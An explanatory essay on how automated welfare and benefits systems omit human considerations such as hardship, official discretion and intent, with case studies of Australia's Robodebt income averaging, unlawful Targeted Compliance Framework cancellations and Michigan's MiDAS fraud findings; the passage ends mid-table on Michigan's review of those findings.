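# What failed welfare and benefits algorithms show about omitted human considerations

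## How benefits algorithms decide, and how a human consideration drops out

Governments pay unemployment benefits, child benefits, student grants and pensions, and many also pay for help at home for people who are ill or disabled. Software now makes or prepares a large share of the decisions about this support. An allocator is a system that decides or recommends who receives a benefit or service, and how much. Some allocators issue decisions with no official involved. Others give an official a recommendation, a summary of the case or a set of matched records, and the official decides. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian government agencies, covers all of these, from software that calculates a payment from a formula in a statute to machine-learning tools that make predictions.

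Several benefits algorithms in Australia, the United States and the Netherlands have done serious harm, and in each case something important about a person's life had no effect on the result. An omitted consideration is a fact or value that should influence a decision but cannot change the system's output. Hardship is the harm a decision causes to the person it affects, such as debt, eviction, illness or lost care.

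Most of the systems behind these failures were technically simple. Some were rule-based, meaning they applied fixed, hand-written rules to recorded facts without learning from data. Others were small statistical models. Australia's information regulator also counts simple tools as automated decision-making. OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* asks agencies to disclose every type they use, including simple calculators. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, distinguishes software that applies existing written rules from software that imitates past human decisions and software that learns to predict an outcome. The problems it describes with the first kind include coding errors, lost flexibility and people having no way to object, none of which comes from machine learning.

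### Three jobs

Irene is an invented claimant. She cleans hotel rooms on shifts that change from week to week, and she has a lung disease that keeps her in bed at times, with months of good health in between. She receives a monthly benefit that falls as her earnings rise, and a few hours of help at home each week. Allocators affect her in three ways.

One is to calculate what the agency owes her, or what she owes the agency. Suppose that for earnings above 200 a month the rule is:

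benefit = 800 − 0.5 × (earnings − 200)

In a month when Irene earns 600, she should receive 600 in benefits. If she reports earning only 400, the agency pays her 700. When her employer's wage record arrives showing 600, the software subtracts the 600 she was due from the 700 she was paid and bills her for 100.

Real systems do this on a large scale. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes how the Netherlands pays child benefit. A municipality registers a birth, the record passes to the Social Insurance Bank, and the bank's software prepares an application for the parents to check. In 2014 computers made 77% of the decisions on these applications, in a scheme with just under two million claimants. Computers also settled about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year, and the incomes they determined went into a national database that other agencies use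 for means-tested payments. Zouridis and colleagues describe the algorithms in both schemes as plain calculations, closer to bookkeeping than to expert judgement.

Another job is to choose whom to investigate. No agency can check every claim, so many rank claimants by a risk score, a number that estimates the chance that a claim is wrong or fraudulent. The arithmetic can be very short. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) sets out a score for finding students who received a grant improperly:

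risk score = R₁ × (R₂ + R₃)

R₁ depends on the type of education. It is 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational training, 1.1 for the two higher levels and 1.0 for a university of applied sciences. R₂ depends on the student's age and distance from the parents' home, and R₃ on age alone. A score from 60 to 79 meant "high risk" and a score from 80 to 180 "very high risk". If two students are the same age, live the same distance from their parents and have R₂ and R₃ values that add up to 70, the one at a university of applied sciences scores 70, which is high risk, and the one in basic vocational training scores 84, which is very high risk. Neither score is evidence that the student did anything wrong. Irene could rank high on a score of this kind just because her pay changes every month and people with changing pay make more reporting mistakes.

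The remaining job is to set how much care or funding a person gets, using a scored questionnaire called a needs assessment tool. An assessor visits Irene and asks whether she can wash, dress, cook and climb the stairs. Each answer carries points, the total puts her in a band, and the band fixes her weekly hours of help.

All three jobs depend on proxies, which are measurable quantities used in place of the things that matter. A wage record stands in for what Irene has to live on, past reporting errors for her honesty, and her answers on one afternoon for what she needs in a bad month.

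### Five places where a consideration drops out

Suppose Irene spends two weeks in hospital and reports her earnings ten days late. Most people would think the hospital stay matters, but it can have no effect on the decision about her benefits. This can happen because the law forbids anyone to consider it, no one records it, the formula doesn't include it, the system's objective outweighs it, or the official who sees it is not allowed to act on it.

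A human consideration can drop out in the law itself, before any software is written. If a statute cancels a month's benefit whenever a report is late, with no exception, even a sympathetic official must cancel it, and software that does the same applies the law correctly. Lawmakers can avoid this by granting discretion, an official's legal power to weigh a person's circumstances when deciding. They often grant it with the word "may", or with a standard that calls for judgement, such as "fit and proper person". The Commonwealth Ombudsman explains that the facts alone do not settle a discretionary decision, because the official also decides how much weight to give each fact.

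The *Regeling van de Minister-President, Minister van Algemene Zaken* (Staatscourant, 2024) instructs Dutch drafters of legislation to give authorities, where necessary, enough room to prevent a decision that would cause disproportionate hardship in a particular case. The reason it gives is that drafters mostly do not yet know the situations in which others will apply a rule. Drafters can set different outcomes for different categories, make the outcome depend on an assessment of the facts, replace a duty with a power, or allow exemptions. If they are unsure that this is enough, they can add a general hardship clause, which lets an authority depart from a rule when its effect would be unreasonable. The law firm De Brauw Blackstone Westbroek compares such a clause to an emergency button.

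A hardship clause does not necessarily give an official that power. The one Dutch lawmakers enacted for income-dependent benefits in the Staatsblad (2020) gives it to the minister, who may issue policy rules for particular cases or groups of cases after agreement with the other ministers concerned. The same act requires the benefits authority to weigh the interests directly at stake, except where a statutory rule limits the weighing. Under a hardship clause like this, Irene's caseworker would still have to wait for a policy that covered late reports from hospital.

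Even where the law allows an official to consider Irene's hospital stay, the official has to know about it. Her form has boxes for earnings and dates but none for illness. The agency gets her wages from her employer's payroll, which shows that she earned less in March but not why. UWV, the Dutch employee insurance agency, says in its *Verdiepingsnotitie bij de notitie regels zijn regels* that it need not look for urgent reasons to make an exception. It has to consider them only if the person raises them or if circumstances point to an exceptional case. This is reasonable for an agency with a large caseload, but it leaves the claimant to raise her illness, so she has to know that it is legally relevant and be well enough to write in.

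A form can also leave out a relevant fact. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a home visit in which an assessor had to record whether a person had any foot problems. The assessor recorded none because the person was an amputee.

The hospital stay may also be on file without affecting the decision. Irene sends a doctor's letter, and a clerk scans it into her record, where staff can read it, but the formula uses only her earnings and the date of her report. The Dutch student score has the same limitation. It uses education, age and distance, so evidence about why a student lives near a parent would not change it. Zouridis and colleagues found a related problem in the Dutch systems they studied, which store some decisions as short codes. When an official later withdraws a decision, the code sometimes cannot be deleted. Staff can only attach a note saying that it is inaccurate,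 and a program that reads only the code will still apply the withdrawn decision.

An algorithm can also take illness into account but give it too little weight because of the goal its designers chose. Predictive software learns to predict a chosen quantity, called the target, which is often a proxy for what the organisation wants. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* cites a study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that picked patients for extra medical support. The developers had it predict healthcare costs, apparently as a stand-in for healthcare needs. Illness raised a patient's score only as far as it raised the cost of their care, and Black patients cost less than equally sick patients who were not Black. The chapter also considers a less charitable reading. If the health system's true aim was to save money, then cost was the right target, and the objection is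 to the aim itself.

Designers who tune a risk score to recover as much money as possible may include illness as a factor and still send Irene an investigator the week she comes home, because they count recovered debt as success and give her distress almost no weight. Designers who fit the bands of a needs assessment tool to a fixed budget may give her points for her bad months, but not enough to reach the next band.

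Finally, an official may know the relevant facts and be unable to use them. Irene telephones and the official believes her, but the screen offers no way to enter a different result. The official lacks an override, the power to replace the system's output with a different decision. Some Australian statutes provide one. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2026), written for officials who commission legislation, raises the question of whether the claimant can then appeal against the substituted decision on its merits.

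Sometimes the law gives officials discretion but the software leaves no room for it. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises job seekers who miss appointments or fail to apply for enough jobs. Until April 2022, the law said an official must reduce or cancel the payments of a person who persistently failed these duties without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official who rejected an excuse also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response, for instance to someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) recounts that nobody changed the software to match. Officials did not consider whether cancellation was right, and the system cancelled the payment as soon as they recorded that there was no reasonable excuse.

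The practice continued until July 2024, and 964 people lost their payments this way. The department's policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording implied. Even before a cancellation, the basic payment for these job seekers started at about 715 Australian dollars a fortnight, well below the estimated poverty line of 978 for a single adult. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful. In December 2025 the department accepted the recommendations addressed to it in a second report on the same system, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025).

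Other agencies leave the decision to an official. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a Dutch municipality that uses a rule engine called Avola to check welfare eligibility against the written law. Legal experts check the coded rules, and caseworkers consult the result while making their own determination. Caseworkers can still consider a fact that the rules leave out, if they have the time and the law allows it. In Australia, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025) warns that automation becomes riskier the more human thought a decision needs. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating discretion, because the courts have not settled whether a person must always exercise it.

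Officials' discretion has also led to unfair decisions. Zouridis and colleagues recall that Dutch officials once gave female students smaller grants because women were supposed to be able to sew their own clothes. Fixed rules stop an individual official from doing that. But according to Zouridis and colleagues, automation also moves discretion to the people who choose the data and write the software, who never meet a claimant. Whoever set the value of 1.2 for basic vocational training in the student score made a single judgement about every student on those courses.

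### Wrong results and harsh ones

Irene could receive two letters from the agency in the same month. In the first, the agency demands repayment of 300 that she does not owe. Her employer's payroll office filed her wages of 600 twice, so the record shows 1,200. The formula gives a benefit of 300 for those wages, but she received a benefit of 600. In the second letter, every figure is correct, and the agency demands the whole 600 because her report was late and the statute cancels the benefit for that month.

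The first is a wrong result, where the calculation rests on a false fact, a coding error or a misreading of the law. Better records would prevent it, and an appeal body that looks at her payslips can correct it. The second is a harsh result, where the calculation is correct but its effect is unacceptable. More accurate data would not change it. Irene needs a different rule, a hardship clause that covers her case, or an official who has the discretion to count the hospital stay and can override the calculation.

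Whether a harsh decision is also unlawful depends on the law as well as on the software. The day before the Australian amendment, it could be harsh but lawful to cancel the payment of a job seeker who had missed a morning appointment and come in that afternoon. A day later, it was unlawful to cancel the payment without asking whether cancellation was appropriate, although the program had not changed.

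Risk scores blur the distinction further, because a score can be accurate for a group but wrong about a person in it. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of an insurer that charges more for red sports cars because their drivers have more accidents. The statistics may be sound, but they don't fit a skilled driver who pays the higher price. Similarly, if people with irregular wages make more reporting errors, Irene's high score is statistically accurate even when her own reports are perfect. Whether the score harms her depends on how the agency uses it. An investigator who asks for her payslips will find no errors, but an agency that treats the score as proof will falsely accuse her.

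## Robodebt: averaged income and unchecked debts in Australia

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government demanded that hundreds of thousands of people repay benefits, using a calculation that it later admitted had no proper legal basis. The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, known as Robodebt, through its benefits agency, Centrelink. The calculation spread the earnings an employer had reported for a year or part of a year evenly across that period and treated the average as the person's income for each fortnight.

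Robodebt raised debts without regard to when people earned their income, which the law required officials to take into account, or to what a debt notice would do to someone who was ill, poor or in crisis. Much of the public evidence on both omissions comes from a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry that the government set up in August 2022. Commissioner Catherine Holmes delivered its report in July 2023.

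### From a tax record to a debt

Centrelink calculates income support by the fortnight. People report what they earned each fortnight, and the payment falls as earnings rise. The Australian Taxation Office records the total that each employer paid a person over the financial year, with dates of employment. For the three financial years from 2010–11 to 2012–13, officials had 866,857 cases in which the two records did not match. Robodebt began with those cases, and the government later added five more years.

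Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the Commission's account of the procedure. The software compared the income an employer had reported with the income the person had declared. If the two differed, the department told the person to explain the difference online. If the person did not respond, could not explain the difference, or accepted the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period under review, which was often the employment period the employer had given. The software counted an overpayment for each fortnight in which the average was high enough to reduce the benefit. The total became the person's debt, and the department could add a 10% penalty.

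The government then collected the money by deducting it from people's current benefits, seizing tax refunds and withdrawing it from bank accounts, according to Federal Court judge Jonathan Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. In 2017 Centrelink took $11,500 without warning from the account of Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother, according to Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing': robodebt victim's despair* (2026).

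For years before Robodebt, officials compared tax and benefit records and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Compliance officers spoke to the person, read the file and used their legal powers to get details from employers. They reviewed about 20,000 files for each financial year. They rarely averaged income, and when they did, the person had usually agreed that the average reflected their real pay.

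Under Robodebt, the employer's figure was enough to create a debt unless the person could contradict it. This reversed the burden of proof, because the person had to disprove a debt that the authority had not proved. People had to find payslips or bank statements that could be five years old, and nobody had told them at the time that they would need them.

### What averaging did to irregular earnings

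Leo, a hypothetical warehouse worker, earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, from July to December. Then his shifts stop, and he spends the 13 fortnights from January to June on benefits, correctly reporting no income. His employer keeps him on its books as a casual worker, so its annual return lists his $26,000 as earned over the full year.

The rates in this example are illustrative. Suppose the full benefit is $550 a fortnight. Leo can earn $150 before it falls, an allowance called the free area, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents, a rate called the taper. The software calculates:

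average income = $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight

overpayment = 0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $425 a fortnight

debt = $425 × 13 = $5,525

Leo received $7,150 in benefits and was entitled to all of it. The department demands more than three quarters of it back, and a 10% penalty would add $552.50. Averaging also halves his recorded earnings for July to December, but he claimed no benefit in those months, so the department has nothing to adjust in his favour.

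If the employer had given July to December as his dates of employment, the software would have spread the $26,000 over 13 fortnights, all of them before his first benefit payment, and found no debt.

Another worker could have the same tax record and really owe the money. If she earned $1,000 every fortnight of the year, claimed benefit from January and reported no earnings, Centrelink did overpay her by $5,525. The annual total, a proxy for fortnightly income, is the same for both workers, but an officer could have told them apart by telephoning the employer.

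Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher at the Australian National University, analysed averaging for the Commission. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Whiteford calls the practice completely flawed because it assumed that many people on benefits had stable earnings all year. It worked especially badly for students, who may work full time over the summer and then start a course early in the calendar year. Because the tax year runs from July to June, their wages and study payments can fall in the same tax year. Whiteford also found averaging inconsistent with the policies governments had developed since the 1980s. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, Whiteford says the instability of recipients' earnings had been known "for a long time".

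In 2014 the department itself compared averaged debts with debts that staff had worked out by hand, and the two differed in just over 95% of cases, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). This percentage does not measure the size of the errors or how many people were worse off, but it should have ruled out averaging as proof of an exact sum.

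The formula therefore ignored how Leo's earnings varied from fortnight to fortnight. The Social Security Act based entitlement on fortnightly income and allowed averaging only in limited circumstances. Centrelink had the fortnightly figures Leo reported but replaced them with an average.

### The checks that staff no longer made

The government announced the scheme in its May 2015 budget as part of a package that it expected to save $1.7 billion over five years. To achieve those savings, the department planned to handle most cases entirely online, with little or no work by its staff.

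A pilot in May and June 2015 gave reason to doubt the plan. The department tried to contact 2,600 people, and about 60% did not respond, far more than the budget had assumed. Under the scheme's rules, people who did not respond got debts calculated from averaged income. The Commission concluded that if the full scheme had the same response rate, 60% of the planned cases would end in debts that were probably inaccurate. Staff drafted a brief on the pilot for Kathryn Campbell, the department's secretary and most senior official, but a general manager blocked the brief.

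Staff ran the first version by hand from July 2015, and the online system followed a year later. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told supervisors in early 2016 that the process did not gather the information needed to investigate a discrepancy properly. In January 2017 another Centrelink worker went to a journalist. Self Employed Australia published extracts that include this worker's list of faults. According to the list, the system counted some income twice because it had misidentified an employer. The worker also reported that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already supplied.

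The department publicly dismissed the worker's claims as incorrect, but in February 2017 it began to require a manual step before the system could calculate an averaged debt. This returned an official to the process, but the official applied the same rule. Over the next three financial years, between 52% and 66% of the debts still used averaging, according to the Attorney-General's Department summary.

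About 80% of the letters sent between July and December 2016 eventually led to a debt. That 80% included debts calculated from averaged income for people who had never replied, so it did not show that 80% of the letters were right. Critics called the other 20% the error rate, although a letter that led to no debt did not necessarily contain a false figure, since the department was asking about a real difference between two records. After the changes of February 2017, about 48% of the people who received a first letter ended up with no debt.

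### Legal advice that officials avoided

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised in late 2014 that a debt calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015 officials told Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, in a briefing that the plan would need a change in the law. By the time the proposal reached Cabinet in March, officials had removed every explicit reference to averaging and added an assurance that the way income was assessed would not change.

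The Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, set out to mislead Cabinet. It also found that Campbell knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. Morrison had signed the briefing, and in the Commission's view he allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal position had apparently changed.

When complaints reached the newspapers at the end of 2016, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the national government, opened an inquiry. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, decided to withhold the 2014 advice from the inquiry. The department later sent that advice along with new advice defending averaging as a last resort, and falsely told the Ombudsman that the scheme had been adjusted to meet the earlier concerns. The Ombudsman gave weight to the department's assurance that the scheme was lawful.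 Both departments then cited the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme, as the Attorney-General's Department summary recounts.

Officials let other chances to stop the scheme pass in a similar way. The consultancy PwC had nearly finished a critical report in 2017 when Campbell decided that her department should not accept it. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services draft advice on whether averaging was lawful. Social Services paid the invoice but never had the advice finalised, and more than a year later Centrelink was still raising debts based on averaged income. The Commission traced much of this to a culture in which officials knew that the government wanted savings and that their superiors did not want bad news.

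### Illness, poverty and deaths

Better income data would have given Leo the right result, but the department could not have used it to judge whether he could cope with a debt notice. The Commission wrote that "Empathy could not be programmed into the Scheme" and found that the harms went beyond false and inflated debts, because the automated process was also very poor at recognising vulnerable people.

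As a safeguard, department staff could place a vulnerability indicator on a person's file, for instance for mental illness or homelessness, and the system could then offer that person a review with a staff member's help. The Commission called this safeguard hopelessly inadequate. Officials had decided that some indicators were irrelevant to debt reviews, including those for people just out of prison and people with heavy caring responsibilities. For at least part of the scheme's life, only current indicators counted. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that indicators could also lapse, which left people in serious difficulty exposed to the scheme.

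The safeguard also worked only if someone had recorded the problem. In September 2015 the department learned that one man had anxiety and depression and had reported suicidal thoughts. Nobody put an indicator on his file, and he later died by suicide. The department's investigation looked at whether staff had followed procedure, but it missed that his file should have had an indicator. The Commission found that Campbell and a deputy were mainly concerned with distancing his death from the debt system.

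The Commission heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide. It also knew of another death that appeared to have resulted from a letter in 2017, and Holmes was confident that there were more. Services Australia, the agency that took over from Human Services, could not say how many, and Holmes accepted that a reliable number would be hard to collect. By July 2017 Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, knew of at least two deaths in which relatives had named the scheme as a factor, but he did not order a comprehensive review.

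Witnesses who had lived with the debt told the Commission that they felt like criminals. Ministers had encouraged this by blurring the difference between fraud and honest mistakes, although fraud made up a tiny share of the system's losses. Some staff heard suicide attempts over the phone.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including some on automated decisions in general and four on vulnerability. The Commission wanted the agency to record any circumstance that affects a person's capacity to deal with a debt review, to stop vulnerability indicators from expiring automatically, and to contact the person before removing an indicator. It also wanted officials to identify in advance which vulnerable groups a new compliance programme would reach and decide how to treat them. These measures would record the missing facts, but someone would still have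 to decide whether a recorded illness should change the deadline, the method of contact or the decision to pursue the debt at all.

### How the scheme ended

People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could set aside Centrelink's decisions and began overturning averaged debts in 2016. On 8 March 2017 the tribunal ruled that averaging was unlawful because it gave too little evidence for the calculation. The department did not appeal, and the head of its appeals branch later accepted that this was an admission that the ruling was correct. But the ruling cancelled only one person's debt, and the department kept averaging other people's income. Terry Carney, a law professor whose tribunal decisions had criticised the scheme, published an article on its legal faults in April 2018, but this had no effect either.

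Court cases were harder for the government to ignore. Madeleine Masterton asked the Federal Court to review her debt on 4 February 2019. Five days later the department recalculated it. The Commission found that the government was trying to avoid a ruling on averaging. In March the government's own solicitors advised in a draft that Masterton had good prospects of success.

Deanna Amato filed a similar case in June. On 24 September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that averaging could not support the debts. In October barristers advised that the government had no properly arguable defence to Amato's claim. Stuart Robert, by then the responsible minister, did not learn of the Solicitor-General's opinion until 29 October. On 19 November Robert announced that the government would no longer raise debts from averaging alone. Later that month the Commonwealth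 consented to court orders declaring Amato's debt invalid. The scheme closed on 30 June 2020.

On the day of Robert's announcement, lawyers filed a class action led by Katherine Prygodicz. The Commonwealth settled it a year later, on the day the trial was due to begin, and in June 2021 the court approved a payment of about $112 million. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, the payment was interest on money the government had actually collected, and it went to the people who had paid that money.

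The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These documents supported a more serious claim, misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that an official knew an act was unlawful and likely to do harm, or was recklessly indifferent to both. Two members of the class action applied in September 2024 to appeal against the 2021 settlement. The parties reached a new agreement at mediation before a court heard the appeal, so no court has decided whether officials committed misfeasance.

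Justice Beach approved the new agreement on 23 June 2026. The Commonwealth must pay up to $548.5 million on top of the earlier $112 million. The $548.5 million consists of $475 million in compensation, $60 million to run the payments and $13.5 million in legal costs. A litigation funder receives $35 million of the compensation. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people have registered.

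People who repaid an unlawful debt can claim $1,750 without evidence of loss, unless a later recalculation showed that they owed at least as much as the government had collected. People excluded by that recalculation, and people who never repaid anything, can claim $1,000 if they show that the demand caused them a loss. Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. The agreement also covers people who became mentally ill because of the death of someone close to them, if the debt materially contributed to that death. Claimants are currently projected to receive the last fixed payments by February 2027 and the last individual payments by the end of July 2028.

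### Counting the people and the money

Published figures for Robodebt differ, mostly because they count different things. The Federal Court of Australia's class action judgment, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), records that the Commonwealth unlawfully asserted at least $1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly $4,070 each, and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. It also records the Commonwealth's admission that it had no proper legal basis for debts averaged from tax data. The Commission's report gives amounts less than 1% lower, with $746 million refunded to the same 381,000 people and $1.751 billion in debts written off. These refunds and write-offs happened later than the demands.

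The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. The court counted only people whose debts were based at least partly on averaging, so the 500,000 figure probably includes people the court left out, such as those who received a letter and then supplied their own income details.

Some people whose debts were unlawful did owe the government money. The settlement has a category for people whose recalculated debt equalled or exceeded what the government had taken from them. The government had to give up the averaged debts because it had not proved them, and nobody has established how many of the 433,000 people owed nothing.

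The scheme cost more than it saved. The government budgeted for $4.772 billion in savings but achieved about $406 million, while running the scheme and winding it back cost $971 million. The Commission therefore put the net cost at about $565 million. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) gives a cost of more than $2.4 billion. This figure probably counts the abandoned debts as a cost, since the $1.763 billion in asserted debts and the two settlements add up to $2.42 billion. The government had never collected much of that debt and had no right to demand it.

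### Misconduct findings

The Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed chapter of its report. The NACC found that two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct and the other four did not engage in corrupt conduct, according to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* identifies the two as Withnell and Wilson. Morrison was one of the other four. The NACC published its findings on 11 March 2026 and decided not to refer anyone for criminal charges, a decision de Somerville called "grossly disappointing". Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that the sealed chapter is now public and that the other investigations it recommended, including one by the federal police, are complete.

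### Automatic cancellations under the Targeted Compliance Framework

While the Royal Commission was hearing evidence about Robodebt, the software behind the penalty system for job seekers, the Targeted Compliance Framework, was cancelling payments without the discretion Parliament had introduced in April 2022.

Besides the 964 people who lost their payments in this way, another 45 lost theirs through a second kind of cancellation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the system kept making these cancellations after the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) paused them on 24 September 2024. Information Age's *'Not lawful': Govt system cancelled 1,009 job seekers' benefits* counts both groups. DEWR staff told the Ombudsman's office about the first group in late November 2024, four months after the last of those cancellations.

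The second group lost their payments under a rule about reconnection requirements, which are tasks that job seekers must complete to restart a payment DEWR has suspended. If they do not complete the task within four weeks, DEWR can cancel the payment. According to DEWR's *Assuring integrity Targeted Compliance Framework*, these cancellations resumed on 26 October 2026, along with suspensions for people who refuse suitable work.

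DEWR's secretary had committed to restarting each penalty only when satisfied that the decision process and the software would work as intended and within the law, according to DEWR's *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*. Brookes (2026) reports in *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot* that the department said it was making the necessary IT changes and improving guidance and training.

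The Antipoverty Centre and four other welfare and legal groups that advise DEWR on the framework objected in a joint statement, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026). They said that the department had not answered their questions and might not have enough staff to handle the extra calls. They put the number of payments cancelled under these rules at more than 80,000 in a single year before the pause. That figure is a better guide to how many people the restored penalties could reach than the Ombudsman's 1,009 cases, which cover only cancellations the software made without lawful authority. DEWR expects to bring back the remaining penalties in early 2027.

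## Michigan's unemployment system: fraud inferred from mismatched records

From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency used software to accuse tens of thousands of people of lying to get benefits. When the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, found a difference between what an employer and a claimant had reported, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. In many cases it then issued a finding of deliberate fraud with no official involved. Like Robodebt, this reversed the burden of proof, but the accusations in Michigan concerned people's honesty as well as their income.

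The omitted consideration was intent. People receive excess benefits for many reasons, and an overpayment is fraud only if the recipient knowingly gave false information or concealed something. MiDAS had no way to determine whether a recipient had done either.

### From a mismatch to a fraud finding

The state hired the software company FAST Enterprises to build MiDAS and the consulting firm CSG Government Solutions to help plan and manage the project. The request for bids called for a system that could decide every type of issue "without staff intervention", including cases where someone had not answered a questionnaire, according to *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2021 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a case brought by five claimants.

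In December 2020, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the procedure in an earlier ruling in the same case, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. MiDAS followed "logic trees", branching sets of fixed rules that the agency supplied. When it detected a discrepancy, it generated a questionnaire. People had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic correspondence, or 14 if they used paper. If no answer arrived in time, MiDAS issued a finding, usually at night, that the person had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency.

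Answering the multiple-choice questions did not always help, because some answers led to a finding of intentional fraud even if the person also indicated that any false information was unintentional.

MiDAS then sent the person two notices with the same title and form number. One explained why the agency thought it had overpaid them, for instance because they had quit a job voluntarily. The other accused them of misleading the agency, but neither notice gave a reason for believing they had done so on purpose. The person had 30 days to appeal, and the notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause. After that, MiDAS demanded repayment with interest and a penalty. If the person did not pay, MiDAS arranged to intercept their state and federal tax refunds, and if those did not cover the debt, the agency took money from their wages.

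The penalty could be four times the overpayment, a rate set in state law (Associated Press, 2017). Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the five claimants, received a demand for $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of four times that amount, $28,380.

Cahoo had stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. In May 2014 the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account and emailed her to check it. She said she never saw the questionnaire and admitted that she sometimes deleted the agency's emails because she was no longer seeking benefits. A year later, because she had not replied, the agency found that she had committed fraud. She discovered the full amount on her credit report while she was considering bankruptcy. Another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, had moved, and the agency sent her questionnaire to her old address. It collected $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages.

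Claimants were sometimes partly to blame for not answering. They had agreed to check their accounts or keep their addresses up to date, and records suggest that some did open their accounts. But the questionnaire did not warn them that the agency would treat silence as fraud. The previous version had included this warning, and CSG had advised the agency to make the form even clearer.

### Why a mismatch cannot show intent

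Suppose 100 people each report $300 in wages for a week in which their employers correctly report $400. Ten of them lied, and the other 90 made a mistake, such as entering their take-home pay instead of their pay before tax. All 100 cases show the same $100 difference, so a rule that uses only the difference has to treat them alike. If the rule labels every case fraud, it is wrong about 90 people. Better wage data would not help, because the employers' figures are already correct.

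An unanswered questionnaire adds little evidence of lying, because it counts as evidence only if liars are less likely to answer than honest people. Some liars may well avoid the question, but honest people also fail to answer when they have moved or stopped checking an account they no longer need.

Mendyk accepted that she had reported the wrong wages but said she had done it by accident. An interviewer could have asked how she worked out the figure, whether she counted wages when she earned them or when her employer paid them, and whether she had made the same mistake in other weeks. The agency suspected another claimant, Khadija Cole, of hiding vacation pay for one week in March 2014. It could have asked her when the employer paid it, which week it covered and whether she knew that it counted. People can lie in interviews, but an investigator can check their answers against payslips and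 earlier claims.

The agency's older questionnaires had collected more of this information. They set out the grounds for suspicion and let people answer in their own words. CSG advised the agency to reverse a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought doing so was too punitive. It also suggested removing some answers that led to a finding of no fraud, such as those about whether the overpayment resulted from a mistake. The agency introduced a multiple-choice form that MiDAS could process. CSG had wanted an examiner to review the software's recommendations, but the agency let MiDAS decide cases alone.

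### Wages spread over a quarter

Some people accused of fraud may not have been overpaid at all. Employers often reported wages by the quarter, while Michigan paid benefits by the week. When the agency had no reliable weekly figures, it followed CSG's advice and spread a quarter's wages evenly across the weeks in that quarter. This could create false debts, as Robodebt's averaging did.

In Cole's second case, the agency recorded wages of exactly $733.45 for each of the 13 weeks from April 5 to June 28, 2014. Dividing a quarterly total of $9,534.85 by 13 would give that figure. The agency calculated that it had overpaid her by $362 a week, or $4,706 in all, and added a penalty of $18,824. Cole later admitted fraud in a bankruptcy agreement under which the state accepted $7,523.83 to settle a debt of $21,569.83. Her admission is weak evidence of intent because the agreement cut her debt by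 about two thirds.

### The state's review of its fraud findings

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer at the agency, testified that he had recommended against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". In August 2015 the agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, switched off automated fraud decisions after staff reported that MiDAS was treating matters such as late filing as fraud. The next month an official at the US Department of Labor told her that every fraud finding needed a complete investigation and that an automated system could not conduct one. Moffett-Massey replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations.

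The state then reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the MiDAS period that people had not appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate results for two groups:

| | Fully automated | Partly automated |
|---|---|---|
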